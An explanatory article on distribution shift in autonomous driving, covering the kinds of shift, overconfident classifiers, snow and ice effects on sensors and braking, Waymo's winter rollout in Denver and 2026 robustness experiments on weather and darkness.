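# Distribution shift in autonomous systems: failures in winter conditions, under spoofed signals and with moving targets

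## What distribution shift is and where it enters an autonomous system

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build and test a system and the data the system receives in use. The term comes from machine learning, where a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Such a program usually does well on new examples that resemble the ones it learned from, but engineers can't tell from a good test score how well it will do on examples that don't.

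Distribution shift matters much more for driverless cars, drones and ships than for a program that sorts holiday photographs, because these vehicles act on their outputs, often with nobody checking. They also work outdoors, where snow falls, people can fake radio signals, and pedestrians can move in ways that don't appear in the training recordings. The car is the easiest case to analyse because its developers have described its components in some detail.

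### One cycle of a driverless car

A driverless car turns raw sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. The classical design divides this work among modules that pass results to each other. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, which documents an open-source driving program, describes the flow as sensing, localization, perception, planning and control.

An autonomous system gets its raw input from sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, radar measures range and speed, and lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, supplies a position, and an inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation.

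Perception turns these readings into a list of objects and surfaces, such as a cyclist, a kerb or a red light, with their positions. Neural networks became dominant in this stage first. *STCLocker* (2025), a paper on testing driving software, describes perception in modular systems as mainly deep learning, and Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* lists lidar object detectors among the learned parts of an otherwise rule-based stack.

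Localization, which works out where the car is, still uses classical methods. In the default setup described in Autoware's *Localization*, one module matches the latest lidar scan to a stored three-dimensional map. Another tracks motion by combining data from the inertial unit with the vehicle's own speed reading. A Kalman filter merges the two, giving more weight to the source with the lower expected noise, and its position estimate is the starting point for the next scan match.

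This chain has no training set, but it still relies on assumptions. Autoware's *Localization component design* puts the error of lidar-to-map matching at about 10 centimetres in a built-up area and lists conditions that can disrupt it, including snow cover and new buildings since the survey. Tunnels block satellite signals, slippery roads make wheel-speed readings wrong, and the bias of an inertial unit varies with the surrounding temperature. Fusing several sensors helps with most of these problems, but it helps less when one snowfall hides the lane markings, changes the shapes that the lidar matches to the map and makes the wheels slip at once.

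Motion forecasting predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Most current forecasters are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical pipeline, in which a planner uses these forecasts to choose a path and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Planners can be rule-based or learned. Version 2.0.0 of Autoware uses rules by default and offers a learned planner as an option. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a system that relies more on learning. One large model fuses sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it.

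Control is the most traditional part. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes two common methods. A PID controller corrects the steering based on the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Model predictive control simulates the car a short way ahead and picks the commands that track the path best. The simulation relies on an estimate of how the car responds to its tyres and brakes, and ice changes that response.

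Some developers replace most of this modular pipeline with a single end-to-end network that maps sensor data to a path. That changes where an engineer can look for a mistake more than whether mistakes happen. In a modular car, errors pass from one module to the next. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Kapse also points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, so the rest of the information in the image is lost before the planner runs.

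According to *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most work on distribution shift concerns perception (weather, light, sensor characteristics), some concerns forecasting and planning under different traffic rules and social norms, and little deals with changes in how the vehicle handles. Forecasting deserves more attention than it tends to get, since a car can detect every object correctly and still predict badly. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests for this with two datasets. One varies weather, city and time of day, and the other leaves certain manoeuvres out of the training data but includes them in the test.

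### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the right answer, such as "pedestrian". The joint distribution p(x,y) states how often each pairing of input and answer occurs. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use:

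p_train(x,y) ≠ p_use(x,y)

They wrote the paper partly out of irritation with the vocabulary. They counted six other names for the same idea, and found definitions of "covariate shift" that contradicted each other. The usage that has mostly won out follows from a rule of probability, which lets one split the joint distribution in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of an input given the answer. The types of shift differ in which factor changes.

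**Covariate shift** changes p(x) but leaves p(y|x) alone. The inputs look different or come in different proportions, but the right answer for each input stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Falling snow has much the same effect, since it changes how a pedestrian looks in the image but not the correct label.

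**Label shift** changes how often each class occurs, p(y), but not how each class looks, p(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which the disease becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray. A car encounters label shift when it goes from a quiet road to the street outside a stadium after a match. Suppose a pedestrian produces a certain dim upright shape four times as often as a post does. If the training roads had nine posts for every pedestrian, the probability that the shape is a pedestrian is 4/(4+9), about 31%. Outside the stadium, with as many pedestrians as posts, it is 4/(4+1), or 80%. A classifier that still uses the training ratio labels the shape a post there.

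**Concept shift** changes the right answer for a given input. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is prohibited unless a sign allows it. A planner trained on Los Angeles traffic could receive an identical image in Manhattan and wrongly turn right on red.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the cases in which both factors change together, which they considered rarer and too hard to solve. It looks doubtful that these cases are rarer in driving. Snow changes what the cameras record, and for a planner with no measure of tyre grip, it also makes a safe following distance unsafe.

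New classes are also hard to categorize. If a kind of vehicle never appeared in the training data, Hodge and colleagues count it as label shift, while Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call it semantic shift. Lipton and colleagues exclude this case because their method requires training examples of every class. Such an input can more simply be called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the inputs in the training data. The opposite is in-distribution.

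### Confident, wrong and silent

Training adjusts a network until it makes few mistakes on its examples. Tamang and colleagues set out why this normally carries over to new cases. With a loss L that scores each mistake of the model f, the average over n training examples is

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and as n grows, this average approaches the expected loss in the world. The condition is that the examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the world. Without it, the average is still a precise number, but it describes other roads. More data of the same kind won't repair that. Another million miles on dry asphalt sharpens the estimate for dry asphalt.

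Training also rewards shortcuts. Tamang and colleagues describe a model that learns "dog" from pictures of dogs on grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Similarly, if nearly every car in a training set is on a dark road, a detector can learn to rely on the dark strip under the car, because doing so helps in training and is never penalised there. When snow covers the road, that cue disappears and the detector may miss the car.

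Distribution shift doesn't necessarily lower a classifier's confidence. A typical classifier computes a score for each class, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs add up to 1 whatever the input was. Suppose a classifier whose only classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist is given an image of a moose. If the scores are 6, 1 and 0, the output for "car" is 99%. That figure shows that "car" scored much higher than the other two classes, but it doesn't measure whether the input resembled any car in the training data.

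The probability a classifier reports can even rise with distance from the training data. In a toy problem used by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, each example has a single measurement x, the training examples cluster around −2 and +2, and the probability of one of the classes is 1/(1+e^(−x/0.2)). A classifier that has learned this curve exactly gives 0.993 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 2. At x = 10, where there were no training examples, it gives a value even closer to 1.

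In real networks, some strange inputs do produce low confidence, but not reliably. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts a driving model during use, partly by pushing it towards confident outputs, but notes that confidence "alone does not guarantee semantic correctness under distribution shift". The method therefore adds a check against the car's observed motion.

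An ordinary program often halts when its input breaks a rule. A neural network gives no error message under distribution shift because its input rules concern only format, such as the number of pixels and the three colour values for each. An image of a white-out meets these rules as well as an image of a sunny street does, so the network processes it and sends the planner a result in the usual form. If the network misses a pedestrian, the list of objects the planner receives has no entry for that person, just as it would if the crossing were empty.

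Classical estimators have a similar problem. A Kalman filter reports an uncertainty with every position, but the textbook form computes it from noise levels that engineers set beforehand, not from the actual measurement errors. Autoware runs a separate diagnostic module alongside the filter to flag unreliable estimates.

In a test, a person has already labelled every object, so mistakes can be counted, but a car on the road has no labels to check its predictions against. Weimer (2019), in the University of Pennsylvania lecture *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, explains that concept shift is unobservable without labels if the distribution of inputs stays the same and only the correct answers change. Unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect, and a car can run a monitor that looks for them. But Weimer warns that detecting a shift doesn't measure performance, because many covariate shifts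 do the classifier no harm.

### How an average hides a weak condition

Take an invented detector that finds 98% of objects in clear weather and 70% in snow. If a fraction s of the objects appear in snow, the overall rate is

0.98 (1 − s) + 0.70 s = 0.98 − 0.28 s

The detector finds 97.7% of objects in a test set with 1% snow. With the same parameters, it finds 89.6% in a month with 30% snow, so the share it misses more than quadruples, from 2.3% to 10.4%.

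The detection rate in snow barely affects the test score. A detector that found nothing in snow would still score 97.0% on that test set, and a difference of 0.7 points is easy to attribute to noise. Only 100 of the 10,000 test objects stand in snow, so an estimated 70% detection rate there is also uncertain by about nine points either way.

This particular problem is easy to fix by reporting the rate for each condition and recomputing the average for the mix of conditions expected in use. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) does something similar with real road tests, adjusting the score from one day to the mix of traffic scenarios on later days. The paper also reports on a classifier trained to tell one week's scenarios from another's, in the same region and with the same driving software. It was right 53.4% of the time, slightly better than a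 coin toss. Different regions were easier to tell apart. The paper adds that a detectable change in the mix need not move every performance measure by the same amount. This fits the example above, where a month with more rain would not change the detector's score if the detector worked equally well in rain and sunshine.

Reweighting can't account for conditions missing from the test. If the 100 objects were in light flurries, the 70% rate is a poor guide to performance in a blizzard, and if the test set had no snow, there is no snow rate to reweight.

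### Weather, adversaries and the car's own actions

Natural shift is a change in conditions that no one brings about to make the system fail. Examples include changing seasons, blurred lenses and sensor mountings that work loose. Hodge and colleagues also include a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. Engineers can in principle estimate how often such conditions occur.

Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real, whereas jamming only drowns out the real one. Suppose one input in a million makes a detector fail. In ordinary traffic, that input adds little to the average error rate, but an attacker who has found it can make it every input the car receives at a given junction. Miles of uneventful driving are therefore very little evidence of how the detector will perform under attack, because the attacker chooses which inputs the car receives.

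The system's own actions can also put it in situations that its training data rarely covers, even in good weather. Suppose a planner learned from recordings of careful human drivers. It steers slightly wrong, and the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb. The next camera frame shows the road from a position that careful drivers rarely occupied, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it. The planner's next command is likely to be worse, and the drift grows.

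Replaying recorded data can't expose this kind of failure. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car under test. The company instead relies on closed-loop simulation, in which the system's own actions determine what it sees next. If the simulated car brakes, for example, the simulated traffic reacts. Waymo also maintains that no amount of simulation or supervised driving reproduces the range of situations a fully driverless car encounters. Waymo has an interest in saying this because it has driven so many driverless miles, but the problem is real, since simulated traffic comes from a model that can differ from real traffic.

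### The operational design domain

No test covers every condition, so developers define an operational design domain (ODD), the range of roads, weather, speeds and light in which a system is meant to work. Safety standards and safety arguments rely heavily on the ODD, because a claim that a car is safe applies only within it. Autoware, for instance, lists operation outside the ODD as a non-goal of its localization component.

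An input can lie inside the ODD and still be out-of-distribution for the network processing it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the detector's ODD, unlike a Chinese sign, but the network may never learn it if only a handful of training images show it. The network can even fail to learn a sign that is well represented in the data, because the training settings with the best overall score happened to work poorly for that sign. The ODD and the range of inputs the network can handle need not match, because the ODD is written in terms such as "light snow" and "up to 50 km/h", while the network's competence depends on its training images.

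## Driverless taxis in snow and ice

A phrase such as "light snow" in an operational design domain covers several separate problems. Falling snow interferes with the sensors, snow on the ground hides the road, and ice changes how the car responds to braking and steering. Waymo took on all of these problems when it opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Denver on 1 September 2026, as Blyn reported in *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that Denver averages about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with under five inches in Nashville, which had been the coldest city in Waymo's service.

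### Falling snow and the sensors

A lidar calculates the distance to an object as d = ct/2, where t is the time its pulse takes to return and c is the speed of light. The echo from a car 50 metres away arrives after about 333 nanoseconds, while a snowflake 5 metres away returns one after about 33 nanoseconds, so the lidar records a point close in front of the taxi where there is nothing to avoid. If enough flakes do this at once, the detector may report an object, causing the taxi to brake unnecessarily.

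Engineers can filter out many of these points because they are scattered randomly and rarely reappear in the same place in the next scan. But a distant pedestrian also produces only a few points, so a filter strict enough to remove all the snow may remove the pedestrian too.

Flakes also block light on its way to and from more distant objects. Suppose a snowfall removes 1% of the light per metre. A pulse that travels to a car 50 metres away and back keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its strength, about 37%. For a car 100 metres away, it keeps 13%. Light also weakens with distance in clear air, so distant dark objects tend to disappear from the scan first. Some lidars record several echoes per pulse, which helps when a flake blocks only part of the beam.

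Snow reduces contrast in camera images, so a pale van in front of a white haze has faint edges. Bright snow also lowers the camera's automatic exposure, which can turn a person in dark clothes into a silhouette. Eran Ofir, who runs the driving software company Imagry, told Smart Cities Dive that low winter sun can blind cameras too. Slush on the lens is probably worse than any of these, because it blurs the same part of every frame until something removes it, while a flake in the air spoils part of only one frame.

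Radar works much better in falling snow. Car radars typically operate at around 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, which is thousands of times longer than lidar's. Waves that long pass through dry flakes with little loss, but they also limit the detail radar can resolve. An antenna of width D can separate directions about λ/D radians apart, where λ is the wavelength. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.039 radians, or about 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. That is enough to detect a car through a snow shower, but often too coarse to separate a pedestrian from a parked van beside them unless the pedestrian is moving.

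Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar partly because each has different weaknesses. This combination helps in falling snow, but it helps less with slush, which can cover every sensor housing on the front of a car within minutes. Even radar is affected, because a wet layer on its cover absorbs much of the signal. Keeping the housings clean is therefore very important. Controlled experiments have measured how much accuracy detectors lose when the view deteriorates.

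### Snow on the ground

When snow covers the lane markings, a car can still find its lane if it knows its position on a stored map. Rajesh Rajamani, an engineer at the University of Minnesota, told MPR News for *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025) that lidar makes this possible even on snow-covered roads, though it works less well while snow is falling. Autoware's developers, however, list snow cover among the conditions that can disrupt matching a lidar scan to a map.

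Both are plausible, depending on the street. Between buildings, much of the scan comes from walls and poles that rise above the snow. On an open road, more comes from kerbs and verges, which ploughs bury. Suppose a plough leaves a bank with a steep face one metre out from the kerb. If the matching program pairs that face with the kerb on the map, it estimates that the car is a metre closer to the kerb than it really is, and the planner corrects by steering a metre towards oncoming traffic.

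A driverless car needs more than its exact position to choose a path in snow, because human drivers often ignore the painted lanes and follow the tyre tracks of earlier cars, and two lanes can become one. The map still shows the original lanes. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems in harsh conditions at the Colorado School of Mines, says in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* that driverless cars on covered roads must rely on maps and on surrounding vehicles. She expects particular trouble on partly covered and unevenly ploughed roads, where human drivers use subtle cues such as the edge of a snowbank.

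### Braking on ice

A tyre can push against the road with a force of at most μ times the weight it carries, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A car of mass m therefore has at most a braking force of μmg, with g = 9.81 m/s². To stop from speed v, the brakes must remove the kinetic energy ½mv² over the braking distance d, so

½mv² = μmgd

The mass cancels, which leaves

d = v²/(2μg)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car's braking distance is about 14 metres on dry asphalt, where the friction coefficient is typically 0.7. On packed snow, where the coefficient is typically 0.2, the distance is 49 metres. On smooth ice, the coefficient can fall to 0.1, which doubles the distance to 98 metres.

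A delay between detection and braking adds to these figures. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and the car travels 7 metres in the half second before it begins braking. On dry asphalt, the car stops after a total of 21 metres. At a friction of 0.2, it is still going at about 40 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. Perfect perception would not have prevented the collision, because the car was going too fast for the surface.

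Downhill slopes increase the difference in braking distance between dry and slippery roads. A 5% downhill slope reduces the effective friction coefficient by about 0.05, which adds roughly one metre to the braking distance on dry asphalt but 16 metres on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.2.

A following distance learned on dry roads can be too short on ice if the car in front has better grip. A planner trained on human drivers in dry conditions might stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which is 28 metres at 50 km/h. If both cars are on the same ice, this gap is still long enough, because each needs 49 metres to brake to a stop. But if the car in front is on a bare patch and stops in 14 metres, the following car has only 28 + 14 = 42 metres available. It travels 7 metres before it starts braking and needs another 49 to stop, so it hits the stopped car at about 27 km/h. On dry asphalt,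 the same gap would have left 21 metres to spare.

Black ice, which Zhu describes as "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors", can leave the sensor data unchanged while changing how the car should drive. For a planner with no measure of grip, this is concept shift.

### Controllers that learned on better grip

Steering has a similar limit. The highest speed at which tyres can hold a car on a level bend of radius r is √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. On a 30-metre bend, this is about 52 km/h at a friction coefficient of 0.7 and 28 km/h at 0.2. A predictive controller set for 0.7 will allow 40 km/h on this bend, and on ice the car will slide wide. The controller then measures a growing error and commands more steering, but front tyres already at their limit can't supply more sideways force. Braking hard makes the slide worse because braking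 and steering use the same grip.

A car can't easily measure the friction coefficient μ by driving gently. A tyre transmits force by slipping very slightly against the road, and under light braking the relation between slip and force is fairly similar on asphalt and packed snow. The surfaces differ mainly in how much force the tyre can transmit before it starts to slide, so a cautious car gets little information about that limit until it comes near it.

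Another problem for learned controllers is that their training covers only a limited range of friction. Engineers often train them in simulation and vary the friction coefficient μ at random between runs, for example from 0.5 to 1.0, so that the controller can't depend on a single value. A controller that doesn't estimate grip must use one driving style that works tolerably across this range. A more capable design infers the grip from how the car responded to the last few commands, and adjusts.

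Neither design has had any training at a friction of 0.2. A network that was only trained to output values between 0.5 and 1.0 may well output 0.5 on ice. The controller would then plan for a braking distance of 20 metres from 50 km/h, when the car needs 49. The network might also do better or worse than this. Engineers have to test its behaviour at this friction because training doesn't determine it.

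The obvious remedy is to include ice in the simulation, which should help as long as the simulated ice resembles real ice. Grip on real ice varies with temperature, tyre wear and any sand on the road, and sometimes changes within a few metres. There seems to be little published evidence on how well this remedy works for road cars.

### Waymo's preparation for winter

Waymo's work on snow goes back to 2012, when it was still a Google project and drove modified Lexus cars on public roads around Lake Tahoe. It returned in 2017 with Pacifica minivans to collect training data, as Fortune (2017) reported. Waymo (2019) described cars that still stopped for a sudden snowstorm, detecting the change in weather and waiting in a safe place until conditions improved. Waymo (2022) described weather simulations that engineers check against recordings from the same sensors the cars use to drive. The company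 also used its weather research to set operating limits.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*, from October 2025, describes the method more fully. The company drove in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, accumulating "tens of thousands of miles" in various kinds of snow. Its engineers made cars lose traction on ice on closed courses, and used simulation for events too rare to wait for, such as heavy snow in New Orleans.

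Some of this preparation addresses the sensors. Heating elements and an automated cleaning system keep the housings clear, and *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, an article from the same month, describes tiny mechanical wipers for the roof lidar. According to Westword, Waymo also changed its radar processing to track objects better in rain and snow. These are sensible measures against slush, and they probably address the easiest part of the problem, since engineers can check fairly directly in a test chamber whether a sensor stays clean.

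To deal with poor grip, Waymo's system also classifies the surface as snow, slush, ice or normal road. When a car detects low traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking, and shares its measurements with the other Waymo cars in the city. A car approaching a slippery junction can then slow down before its own tyres slip. Sharing helps because gentle driving gives little information about grip, and only one car has to detect the slippery surface.

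However, that one car gets no warning, and others may not pass the same spot for some time. According to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*, Waymo operated 60 vehicles across 50 square miles of Denver in autumn 2026. That is about one car for every 0.8 square miles, even if none were parked or charging. Cars would measure busy streets often, but a shaded side street could freeze and thaw between visits.

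Waymo's "tens of thousands" of miles in snow are less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million driverless miles it reported, and far too few to establish a rate for rare, serious crashes. Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's work on weather, acknowledged the scarcity in *Is Waymo ready for winter?* and said the company was using AI methods to augment its data. He said the fifth generation of Waymo's system could handle cold and light snow, and described the sixth as the one for severe winter conditions.

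On 20 November 2025, Waymo began driving in Minneapolis, which its *From the road* (2025) presented as groundwork for a service there. Chen told the Star Tribune that the same system that drives in foggy San Francisco would drive in snowy Minneapolis. The company had written almost the same sentence about Denver a month earlier. Waymo does build one system for all its cities, but expecting that system to perform well in Minneapolis assumes that what it learned elsewhere carries over, which distribution shift puts in doubt.

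### Denver's missing snow

Denver should have been a good test of that assumption before the service opened. Waymo started testing there in September 2025 and originally planned to open the service to the public in early 2026. The city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, as Westword reported, so the cars did little driving on local snow and ice.

In Fish's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Waymo argued that Denver's light snowfall didn't much matter because what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. The company pointed to lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast that season. Experience of falling snow ought to transfer well, since snowflakes scatter laser pulses the same way in Denver as in Buffalo, but experience of particular streets, ploughing habits and patterns of thaw and refreezing seems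 less likely to. Waymo told Westword that it was still working on pickup points around snowbanks and on coordination with local road maintenance.

Outside experts were divided on how Waymo would handle winter. Morteza Lahijanian, a roboticist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Denver Gazette (2025) that he was optimistic because Waymo had moved more slowly than its competitors and had some experience of harsh weather, but added that "we have to see how it unfolds". In another Westword article, Zhu argued that nobody can anticipate every odd case on a winter road, so the system will sometimes have to extrapolate beyond its data on human driving. She expected it to err on the side of caution, with more Waymo cars stopped at the roadside.

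This kind of caution has drawbacks in snow. A stopped car can block a plough, and the car must still brake and steer on the slippery surface to reach its stopping place. Suspending service before the storm arrives avoids both problems. Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher told Smart Cities Dive that for the immediate future the company would pause service in snow that its technology could not handle. It does not necessarily pause long before a storm, however. Waymo had not changed its Atlanta service by the afternoon of 23 January 2026, although ice was forecast for that weekend, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026).

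By August 2026, dozens of Waymo's sixth-generation Ojai vans had been carrying company employees around Denver for more than a month, Chuang reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (2026). When the public service opened in September, The Next Web noted that Waymo had not said whether the cars would drive in snow. In late November, Waymo was still testing its vehicles in winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

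Denver's first snow of the season was late again, falling on 3 December. *Two West Waves Bring Heavy Snow to the Mountains* (Lockley, 2026) gives 19 October as the average date of the city's first accumulating snow. CBS News' *Denver's first snow recorded, rain record set* reports 0.1 inches at the airport, the minimum that counts as measurable, after 0.83 inches of rain, a record for the date. Forecasters expected a colder storm that weekend, with a chance of 3 inches or more in the Denver area.

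There seems to be no public account of what Waymo's Denver cars did on 3 December or whether the company paused them. A pause would not have been unusual for Waymo, which had paused in Los Angeles two days earlier because of heavy rain (*As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A tenth of an inch at the end of a rainy day is a weak test anyway. It could have covered sensors in slush but may not have left much on the roads.

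### The missing figures

Waymo's October 2025 account doesn't separate snow miles driven in light flurries from those driven on packed snow and ice, or miles with a person behind the wheel from miles without one. It also omits how many times a human driver had to take over in snow, the stopping distances from the ice tests, and the snowfall or friction at which the company suspends service. Videos that Waymo released in March 2026 show that its cars can get through some snow, but the company chose which videos to release, so they may not be representative.

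Crash counts alone won't show how safely Waymo's cars drive in snow, because Waymo would have few winter crashes if it parked its cars whenever it snowed. A useful figure would be the crash rate per mile in each kind of winter condition, published with the hours of service that Waymo suspended. At the city council briefing that Denver7 covered, police described four minor crashes involving Waymo cars in Denver, none of them Waymo's fault. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary driving, but the public service had not yet encountered measurable snow.

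City officials told the council that state law prevents Denver from requiring companies to share any data, and that Waymo certified the safety of its own technology by checking a box. The Next Web points out that regulators in the European Union, by contrast, approve environmental restrictions as part of a car's operational design domain. A car that reaches the edge of that domain must manoeuvre into a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can achieve by itself when it can't continue. Waymo plans to start a service in Munich in late 2027, so a European regulator may examine its winter limits before Denver does.

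## Controlled experiments on season, weather and light

Waymo has not published how well its cars drive in each kind of winter condition, but researchers can measure something similar by training a smaller driving program in one set of conditions, changing the conditions, and counting the failures. Three 2026 studies did this for different parts of the driving task. In the two that report snow and darkness separately, darkness reduced performance more than snow did.

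### One factor at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested policies, meaning learned programs that turn camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. They described each environment by five factors, which were scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Most policies learned from recordings of rural roads with cars on dry summer days and then drove in environments that differed from these in one, two or three factors.

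The tests were closed loop and used VISTA, a simulator that redraws recordings of real drives to match where the simulated car has steered. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or about 6.7 seconds. A policy succeeded if the simulator did not stop the run early.

Moving from the countryside to the city reduced success by 31% on average, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain reduced it by 7%. Going from summer to autumn reduced it by about 10%, and going from summer to spring by 15%.

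The paper also reports an 85% drop from autumn to spring, which seems too large for the season alone to cause. The only autumn-trained policy it describes learned from a single recorded drive, so the narrow training data may explain much of the drop.

After training on dry summer days, the best policy succeeded in 99% of episodes on a snowy winter road. This is encouraging, but the policy only had to stay on the road for a few seconds, and tyre grip was not one of the five factors.

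### Do the losses add up?

Success dropped by 28.6% in the city at night, less than with the city or the night alone. If each independently removed 31% of successes, the combined drop would be 52% (1 − 0.69 × 0.69). Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again. Their best policy also did better in the city at night (84.8% success) than by day (60.6%).

Another possible explanation is that the night streets were easier. VISTA builds its scenes from recordings, so the day and night tests probably used different streets. In the city, the same policy also did better in rain (80.7%) than in dry weather, which makes this explanation more plausible.

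Changing season and light together seems to reduce success more than the separate changes would predict. Going from spring days to summer nights cut success by 81%. The paper gives no figure for spring to summer alone, but its spring-trained policy lost 23% on average when one factor changed. Combining that loss with the 31% loss for night would predict a drop of about 47%.

The number of changed factors predicts difficulty poorly. The success rate of a policy trained from scratch fell from 100% to 63% after one change, 56% after two and 49% after three. But the best policy's average rose from 87.6% at two changes to 89.8% at three. Mallak and Maalouf take this rise as evidence that factors interact, but the three-change average covers only three environments, including the snowy rural road with animals, where this policy succeeded 98.7% of the time. The rise may therefore only reflect which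 environments went into each average.

### Changing the appearance but not the road

Separating the effect of weather from that of location requires testing a planner on the same street in different weather. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Constant Eye* with a benchmark called navdream. They took 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM, a collection of real driving recordings, and used an image generator to redraw each one in ten styles, including heavy snow, heavy rain, dusk, motion blur and an old photograph. The road layout, the other vehicles and the human driver's path stay essentially the same, so a change in the planner's score should come from appearance.

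They tested three planners. LTF outputs a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines a noisy path in several steps, and GTRS-Dense chooses from a fixed list of candidates. The score for a path has the form

score = (product of penalty terms) × (weighted average of quality terms)

The penalty terms cover collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. The quality terms include progress, comfort and lane keeping. Because the penalties multiply the rest of the score, a collision can reduce the score of an otherwise good path to zero.

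Each planner had three versions. The first had standard training, and the second also trained on five of the generated styles. The third used DINOv3, a vision network pretrained on a very large collection of images, and kept it frozen, so training on driving data did not change it. All three versions were tested on the five styles that none of them had trained on. The table gives scores on the original images and on these new styles.

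| Planner | Standard training | With five extra styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 (−10.1%) | 85.2 → 81.9 (−3.8%) | 85.7 → 84.8 (−1.0%) |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 (−7.9%) | 86.6 → 82.0 (−5.3%) | 87.3 → 86.7 (−0.7%) |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 (−5.8%) | 87.9 → 85.2 (−3.1%) | 87.8 → 87.2 (−0.7%) |

With standard training, the planners failed in different ways. LTF left the road more often, and its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 92.4 to 87.5. GTRS-Dense mostly lost progress, with its progress score falling from 81.8 to 75.9. In real snow, some of that loss might be good driving, since a car should slow down. The benchmark doesn't account for this because it treats snow purely as covariate shift, changing the image but keeping the correct answer for a dry road.

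The results also average over all five new styles, so they include no separate figure for snow. The test is open loop, meaning that the planner proposes a path for the next four seconds but the proposal doesn't affect what happens afterwards.

### Detectors trained only on clear days

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, studied only perception. They trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a dataset recorded in Switzerland.

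They used mean average precision, a standard score. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the labelled box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Detectors score higher when they find more objects with fewer false alarms, and the score is averaged over the four classes of cars, buses, trucks and people.

The score fell by 50% to 63% at night, depending on the detector. It fell by 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. The results by class are for YOLO11m, which had the best score in clear weather.

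| Class | Objects in snow | Drop in snow | Objects at night | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,371 | 0% | 2,000 | 22% |
| Person | 778 | 10% | 829 | 35% |
| Truck | 173 | 38% | 22 | 91% |
| Bus | 68 | 58% | 57 | 78% |

The overall score gives each class equal weight, so 22 trucks count as much as 2,000 cars. Averaging only cars and people shrinks YOLO11m's drop from 24% to 4% in snow and from 54% to 27% at night. Darkness remains a serious problem, but the evidence that snow hurts detection depends largely on 241 buses and trucks.

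Some of that may be due to the country rather than the snow, because the study changes both together and Swiss buses look different from American ones. YOLO11m also scored slightly higher in Swiss fog than in clear American weather, probably because the foggy scenes were easier in other ways. A test on clear days in Switzerland would separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

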